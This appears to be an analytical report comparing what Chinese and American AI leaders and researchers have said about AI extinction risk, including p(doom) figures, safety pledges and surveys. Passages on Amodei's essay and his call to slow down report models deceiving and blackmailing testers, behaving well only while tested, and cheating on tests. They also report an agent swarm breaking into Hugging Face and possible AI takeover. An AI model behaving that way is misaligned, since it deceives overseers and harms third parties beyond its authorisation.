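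The Beijing signature makes this last reading a little less likely. Zhang has now signed two texts, nineteen months apart and from different organisers, that call for limits on very advanced AI because of the danger. One contains the phrase "existential risks" and the other mentions human extinction. He seems to take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously enough to say so in public. It is still unknown how likely he thinks one is, or whether he thinks it would kill everyone.

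### Pledges by Chinese companies

Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, as the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. MiniMax was one of a few companies that joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all signed at the start.

Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, and to publish its plan for doing this before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still advising Zhipu to publish a full safety framework.

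The commitments do not mention extinction, and a company can accept them even if its head dismisses the idea of extinction risk. For example, the French company Mistral signed, though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", according to the Future of Life Institute.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of domestic AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. This industry body has close links to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, so the commitments cover companies whose heads have not signed any statement about catastrophe.

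Concordia AI reports that the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. It also reports that a July 2025 revision broadened a sixth promise, from advancing research on the safety of frontier AI to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. The revised text does not define the frontier risks. It adds a promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Five more companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, had joined by then.

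A company could keep all these promises without having any view on whether AI might end humanity. The alliance has published 43 examples of how companies carry them out, but Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal much about any single company. DeepSeek's inclusion on the list doesn't clarify Liang Wenfeng's views on extinction.

But the alliance's connections weaken one explanation for the silence of Chinese company heads. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who both hold posts in the government academy and in the alliance, are on the mirrored list of signatories of the Shanghai statement about AI that escapes human control. A company head who avoided that subject was more cautious than two people from a government research institute. He may have had commercial reasons, or he may not have been at the meeting.

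### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

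Amodei is the only company head in that group. His record is fairly consistent. He has signed a statement that extinction risk is a priority and a request for the means to slow down, but not the pause letter or the prohibition. He seems willing to support a slowdown that governments could organise later, but not one that would begin at once.

Fortune named no signer from a Chinese company. The text was a request from lab employees to the American government, so Robin Li or Eddie Wu would have had little reason to sign it, and a Chinese executive who lobbied Washington about the pace of AI would probably have had to justify that at home. The lack of Chinese names on it is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to extinction than the lack of Chinese company heads on the 2023 list, which was open to signers worldwide.

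### The texts side by side

In the table, "American company heads" includes the head of Google DeepMind.

| Text | Date | Host | Chinese company signers | American company heads who signed | Is extinction named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Zhang Peng (Zhipu, chief executive); Li Hang (ByteDance, head of research); Tian Tian (RealAI, chief executive) | None | No, but "existential risks" are |
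| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Zhipu, and later MiniMax, as companies | None in person; all six companies are covered | No |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Tang Jie (Zhipu, chief scientist) | None | No, but catastrophe for "all of humanity" is |
| Chinese industry commitments | December 2024, revised July 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | 17 companies at first, then 22 | None | No |
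| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhu Yibo (StepFun, co-founder); Tian Tian (RealAI, chief executive) | None | Not in the organisers' summary, which covers deception and loss of control |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Zhang Peng (Zhipu, chief executive) | None | Only in the preamble, as a concern people have raised |
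| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None named by Tsinghua University | None named by Tsinghua University | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI labs | None named by Fortune | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Not in the request that Fortune describes |

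## Probabilities given by American lab leaders

Only two heads of large Western AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have publicly given a probability of AI catastrophe, and neither specified a time frame. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai have discussed the question without giving a figure, and there is no known figure from Mark Zuckerberg or Satya Nadella. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave the only estimate in the table for human extinction within a fixed period.

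| Speaker | Date | Venue | Event | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | September 2023 | Senate forum on AI | AI kills everyone | None | "Above zero" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Podcast with Logan Bartlett | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | None | 10–25% |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | *Hard Fork* podcast | P(doom) | None | No number, but above zero |
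| Elon Musk | October 2024 | Investment summit in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | None | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Annihilation" | None | 20% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | P(doom) | None | No number, but "pretty high" |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025 | Axios summit in Washington | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | *MD Meets* podcast | P(doom) | None | No number, but above zero |
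| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind (senior figure) | August 2026 | Interview with Fortune | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not zero" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (senior figure) | 8 September 2026 | Post on X | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

### Amodei's two figures

Journalists often credit Amodei with a p(doom) of 10–25% without saying what he was estimating. The range most likely comes from an October 2023 podcast with Logan Bartlett, a technology investor. Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, or society's failure to cope. Many people could survive such a catastrophe. When Axios repeated the range in 2025, it described the danger as a chance that AI "wipes away our species", a much narrower event.

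The 25% figure comes from Axios' AI summit, where the company's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of extinction risk, because either Amodei was simplifying for a live audience or the figure includes every future that isn't very good.

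Amodei did not list the harms he had in mind. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* (2025) connected the figure to job losses and security risks in its headline, and Amodei talked about unemployment and AI models that cheat on tests in the same interview. But the article does not quote him linking either to the 25%. He had already predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, so he can hardly have meant that job losses of some kind were only 25% likely.

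The Future of Life Institute attributes the 25% to Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he gave that figure at the summit four months earlier.

### Musk's figures

In September 2023, after a closed Senate forum on AI, Musk told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero but low. At a summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI was "most likely going to be great" but put the chance "that it goes bad" at perhaps 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). He also called AI "a significant existential threat" there. At the time, xAI was reportedly negotiating a funding round that would value it at about $40 billion.

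On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, Musk spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation". This is the closest any company head has come to giving a probability of extinction, although he was speaking casually and his "only" was partly a joke.

Musk's estimates seem to rise over these seventeen months, but they are for different events. "Goes bad" could include much more than annihilation, in which case 20% for annihilation alone is a real increase. He may also have just repeated the top of his earlier range. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He gave no percentage then and does not seem to have given a new one since. Axios was still quoting "around 20%" in September 2026, without saying when he gave that estimate.

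### Leaders who decline to give a number

Altman said in October 2025 that the risk is big enough to take seriously. Hassabis said in February 2024 that the question was worth researching carefully. Both answers imply only that the probability is above zero, as does Ibrahim's "not zero". She told Royle that it would nevertheless "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

Pichai gave a more informative answer. He told Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", arguing that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. He therefore has two probabilities in mind, one that assumes nobody reacts and a lower one that accounts for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Amodei and Musk did not specify which they were giving. If two lab heads both say 20%, the one who expects governments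 to step in must think the technology is more dangerous than the one who expects nobody to act.

### Hubinger's figure and the reaction to it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

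Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the probability was ">10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Axios summarized the posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, about four years away, but Hubinger's estimate extended to 2036.

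Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, some company heads may privately hold higher estimates than Hubinger's. But this is one manager's impression of his colleagues. He gave no numbers, and outsiders can't check what his colleagues say in private.

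*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano said that week that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano did not update the percentages he had published in 2023.

Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the reaction to Hubinger was hostile. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios reported that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as either a dreadful public-relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing seems the less likely explanation, because a company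 that wants to sell shares might boast about how powerful its product is but would hardly add that it doesn't know how to control the next version.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, also responded by calling his colleagues to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers."

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. He thought the post drew a bigger reaction because of its reach and the political moment, not obviously because of its argument. The wording of Hubinger's reply probably helped too. Amodei's "really, really badly" is vague, whereas Hubinger, who works on preventing this outcome, wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave a deadline within most readers' lifetimes.

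Axios also wrote that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. To everyone else, Axios wrote, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the company's next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Amodei's estimate is the highest in the table at 25%, followed by Musk's at 20% and Hubinger's at just over 10%, but the true order of how worried they are could easily be the reverse.

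If the chance of extinction is a constant *r* each year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. A 10% risk over the decade means that (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05% a year. Hubinger said "over" 10%, so on this assumption his estimate implies an annual risk above about 1.05%.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% covers three decades, according to Royle. The same calculation gives 0.35% to 0.74% a year, so even Hinton's 20% implies a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's 10%.

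Amodei gave no time span for his 25% estimate, so it can't be converted to an annual probability. It would be about 2.8% a year if he meant the next ten years and about 0.29% a year if he meant the next hundred.

The constant rate is only for comparison. Nobody in this debate thinks the risk is the same each year, because most of it depends on whether and when somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2033 might assign almost all of a ten-year risk to the last three years.

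The estimates also refer to different events. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which presumably includes extinction, but he has never said how much of the 25% extinction accounts for. His probability of extinction would be 5% if it accounted for one fifth, and 20%, the same as Musk's estimate for annihilation, if it accounted for four fifths. Both fractions are hypothetical, and no source supports either.

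"Catastrophic" can describe events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Its examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be about one in eight thousand people alive today, and financial losses need not kill anyone. Quoting this study's "more than 10%" beside Hubinger's could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the experts agree with him.

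Some estimates also come with conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two high figures from researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time span, and has elsewhere said the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. We can't compare either figure with Hubinger's without knowing how likely each man thinks his condition is. For example, if Irving thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of being built, his overall estimate would be at least 25%.

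Other senior figures have given ranges too wide to rank. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave roughly 5% to 50% in 2011. Jan Leike, then one of OpenAI's heads of alignment, gave 10% to 90% in July 2023, a range that includes almost every lab leader's number in this section. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave 0 to 10% in 2025. That is well below the figure his chief executive gave two months later, but the two may refer to different events.

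### What AI researchers estimate

Surveys avoid some of these problems because many people answer the same question. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences since 2016. In the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al.), one group of 655 researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

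The event in the question is close to an existential catastrophe as defined earlier, so it covers more than extinction. Someone who gave 5% may have been thinking mostly of a world in which people survive but are disempowered.

The survey also had two other versions of the question, and no respondent saw more than one of the three. One had no time limit, and the median was again 5%, with a mean of 16.2%. The other asked only about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, which also includes humans using AI as a weapon. Yet the researchers who saw this version gave higher answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, apparently because mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median among specialists, we should not make much of the gap between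 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei, who answered different questions in front of different audiences.

AI Impacts ran a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question, which had no time limit, had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

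The American company heads' estimates are not extreme compared with the answers in this newer survey. Musk's 20% is above the median, and Amodei's 25% is near the 75th percentile. Hubinger's estimate stands out more than a direct comparison of the numbers would show, because he was estimating only extinction within ten years, while the researchers were estimating a broader outcome with no deadline.

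AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take the survey and analysed 1,580 answers, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. The organisers think the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to. The answers were over eighteen months old when they came out, so they predate the 2026 models and the September alarm.

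The middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania took this spread to mean that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a little strong, since three quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, a high probability for the end of humanity or something similar. But the spread does mean that almost any number a company head gives will be close to some researchers' estimates.

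Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round and relayed the complaint that attention to speculative futures draws effort away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In another study, reported by Portfolio, only 3% of over 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. The results of the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

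### Are the numbers only guesses?

Hinton has described such estimates, with reason, as wild guesses and "gut feeling". There are no past cases from which to calculate a probability, and no accepted theory predicts how a superintelligent system would behave. The wide range of estimates is consistent with his description. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, has said less than 0.01%.

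Hinton's estimate also depends on a judgement about how much weight to give other people's views. In June 2024 he said that his personal impression was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who were less worried. Musk and Amodei have never explained whether they make a similar adjustment.

Yet Hinton still gives a number. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He presumably means that nobody can show that 10% is a better estimate than 5% or 20%, but that anyone who says one in a million is claiming to know far more than they do.

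A rough estimate can still guide action. Axios asked whether readers would board a plane at the odds Amodei and Musk give. A passenger can decide not to board without knowing whether the chance of a crash is 10% or 20%. According to a comment published with Hanania's article, a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses. With about eight billion people alive, a safety measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 16 million lives if the risk is 2%, and 136 million if it is 17%. Almost any affordable measure is worth taking in both cases.

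This argument works well for safety research, testing and emergency planning. It is less decisive about whether to build superintelligence at all, because that also depends on how good the good outcomes are and whether someone else would build it anyway. Amodei gave a 75% chance of a very good future alongside his 25% and went on developing AI, but someone who accepted the same numbers could still think he should stop.

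Another comment on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to restrict it would be a mistake, because those estimates may already assume restrictions.

### The search for a Chinese figure

None of the eight Chinese company heads is known to have publicly given a probability of extinction, or of any wider AI catastrophe, in Chinese or English. Searches in Chinese can look for a percentage near phrases such as 人类灭绝 ("human extinction") or 末日概率 ("doomsday probability"), or for "p(doom)", which Chinese writers sometimes leave in English. These searches mostly turn up reports about Hinton, Musk and Amodei.

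Zhang Peng has come closest to giving a probability by signing two texts about the dangers of very advanced AI, but neither contains one. One of the eight may have given a number in a podcast, a staff meeting or a deleted post that nobody has transcribed.

The American lab leaders also gave their figures because interviewers asked. VandeHei asked Amodei directly for his p(doom), and Pichai was talking to a podcaster who volunteered his own estimate of about 10%. P(doom) is now a standard question in American technology interviews, but interviewers in Beijing have less reason to ask it. Robin Li and Eddie Wu may never have been asked for an estimate on the record, and if so, neither has refused to give one.

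Two of the seven Western heads have given a number, and none of the eight Chinese heads has. Even at face value, this difference is small. If we picked two of the fifteen heads at random, both would come from the Western companies 20% of the time (7/15 × 6/14).

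## What American lab leaders say about extinction without giving a number

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all said that AI could end humanity or take control of the future away from humans. Their audiences have included start-up investors, a jury and the UN Security Council. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has put the point more mildly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have mostly dismissed the idea, and Sundar Pichai of Google has said different things to different audiences. Several of these leaders have changed their emphasis over the years, Sam Altman most of all.

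### Altman's changing emphasis

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he told a technology conference that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still discussing this remark eleven years later in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. The conference remark was at least half a joke, so the blog post is better evidence of what he thought.

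In January 2023, an interviewer at an event for venture capitalists asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the worst case was "lights out for all of us", but that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse.

Altman was vaguer before the US Senate that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 blog sentence aloud and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", a phrase the Miami Herald quoted again in *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the statement on extinction. He is unlikely to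 have changed his mind in that time, so he was probably being careful in front of the senators.

For the next two years he was more cheerful. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The only downside he specified in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was upheaval in the labour market. When a Fox News interviewer asked what would happen if AI decided to take over, he replied that tools "in many senses are already smarter than we are" and that society knows how to live with them as long as nobody gets vastly more power than everyone else. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) he wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had started. He listed solving the alignment problem as the first thing to do, but did not mention extinction.

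OpenAI took a graver tone that November in *AI progress and recommendations*. The company wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them, and that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down. The text is unsigned, so it is weaker evidence of Altman's views than his own essays.

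In July 2026, Sam Altman was still reassuring people that AI probably wouldn't kill us all, though he did not rule it out, according to TMZ's paraphrase in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

Altman was more sombre on 23 September, when he briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. The two main dangers he named were people losing control of the future to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would rule out building advanced AI, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. His practical test was looser, requiring only that companies make a strong case that a model will stay under human control before they train it. He also warned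 the council against "doomerism" and promised a "middle path", according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*.

Altman has since kept to the same two dangers. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* quotes him as saying on the podcast of Raj Shamani, an Indian interviewer, that people might cede control to AI by accident or on purpose "and we can't get it back". At the New York Times' DealBook Summit, he called a gradual handover of control to AI a terrible idea, the Bulgarian site Dir.bg reported. Both warnings are about loss of control, which everyone could survive. He no longer talks about the end of the world as he did in 2015, though he now sounds more serious.

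### Amodei on extermination and on slowing down

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on his website on 26 January 2026. He complained that many American policymakers saw nothing to worry about, and wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake".

Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027. He discusses five dangers: the country's own aims, its use by terrorists, its use by a government or company to seize power, economic disruption, and side effects of very fast progress. The first two relate most directly to extinction.

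Amodei thinks such a country could probably take over the world if it chose to, so he considers whether it would. He rejects two opposing views. One, which a footnote attributes to Yann LeCun, is that AI could not develop an impulse to rebel because developers train it to do as it is told. Amodei says this ignores tests in which models have already deceived and blackmailed people. The other is that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, and he says people who believe this treat a tidy theory as proof.

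His own, more modest argument is that training gives models odd behaviours nobody intended, and some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, a model might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because it has concluded that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. Developers may miss such behaviours because a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but says, without giving a figure, that it has "a measurable probability of happening".

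On terrorism, Amodei fears that AI could talk an ordinary person through making and releasing a disease, with casualties "in the millions or more", though this would be far from extinction. His only biological example that goes that far is "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Existing organisms might be unable to digest these bacteria, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life on earth. He calls this risk obscure and says that only an AI far beyond today's could bring it much closer.

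Amodei also writes that the odds are good if people act decisively. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and is more worried than Amodei, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay plays down the central danger by calling it "autonomy risks". He also resented Amodei describing some worried people as "quasi-religious".

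In January Amodei thought that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because rivals, and eventually authoritarian states, would continue. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

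His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. None of this would stop the training of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

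In the November essay he also rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The percentage he gave on stage in 2025 is slightly at odds with this view, although he could have been forecasting how well people will choose.

Amodei addressed the Security Council by video on the same day as Altman. He said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The United States and China both sit on the Council. The American government was probably the harder of the two to persuade, because Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

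### Musk in court

Testifying on 28 April 2026 as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others, Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all", Roytburg (2026) reported. He offered *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. He also compared AI to a very clever child, whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

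Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that people who want to profit from AI must not control it, or it could end up "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The oath adds little weight to this claim, because nobody could prosecute him for saying that something "could" happen. The claim also helped his case that OpenAI had abandoned its duty to protect humanity in pursuit of profit. By then, he had owned a commercial AI company, xAI, for three years. OpenAI replied that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. The judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported.

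Elon Musk's fear of AI predates the trial. In October 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI and more than eight years before he founded xAI, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

### Hassabis and the comparison with other dangers

Hassabis usually compares AI to other global dangers. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, he told the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He said countries had taken too long to act together on the climate and must not repeat that delay with AI. He suggested starting with a scientific body like the UN's climate panel. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear technology and proposed an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

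These comparisons are mostly about how governments should organise themselves. They don't specify how AI would cause harm or how many people would die, and few scientists expect climate change to kill everyone. The interview is therefore weaker evidence of belief in extinction risk than the sentence he signed five months earlier. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he backed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026.

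### The leaders who play the risk down

When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". The following year he called people who talk up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He had a business reason to say so. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Zuckerberg later made a narrower claim, that nothing the industry would build in the next year came near an existential risk. In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he acknowledged "novel safety concerns" without naming any.

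LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, made the most detailed case against extinction risk. In 2023 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals such as humans and does not come with intelligence, and that engineers will give machines other goals. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, and not to build designs that turn out to be unsafe.

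LeCun and Amodei disagree about how much control engineers have over a machine's goals. LeCun thinks engineers can design the goals in, while Amodei thinks training today's models is closer to growing something than to building it. The Hugging Face break-in supports Amodei's view, since nobody had asked the agents to attack that company. LeCun could answer that the break-in reflects a fault of language models, which he has long wanted to replace with systems that have explicit built-in objectives.

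Pichai's position is less clear. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, he described the downside as "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The presenter's voice-over then explained this as control over disinformation and fake images, a much smaller worry than the one Pichai described. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he told an audience of heads of government and investors that "the biggest risk could be missing out", but four months later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was high.

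The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled what the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies had said about extinction up to December 2024. He found that most of them dismissed the risk or played it down. Musk was the only person then running such a company who had explicitly called it existential. Nadella told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, said of AI, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders about the benefits of AI and did not mention extinction.

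Only a minority of American AI company heads warn of extinction. Most of those who do run companies founded to build AGI, while the heads of older, larger technology companies talk much more like ordinary executives.

### Marketing or belief

Many people doubt that the warnings are sincere. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "regulatory capture", or steering the government towards rules that suit established companies and burden their competitors. He had an interest too, since Meta gave its models away and strict licensing might have ended that. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing before Amodei's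 September essay, and that xAI had raised $20 billion.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar charge about countries. It described the call to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, Alberto reported. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China and says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

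Lovely's compilation is good evidence against the crudest version of the theory, that the whole industry spreads fear of extinction to sell AI. If that worked, companies worth trillions of dollars would surely join in. The compilation is weaker evidence against the claim that smaller labs do this, because a start-up can gain from seeming to hold a world-changing technology, while Microsoft or Amazon, which have many other products to sell, might only frighten their customers.

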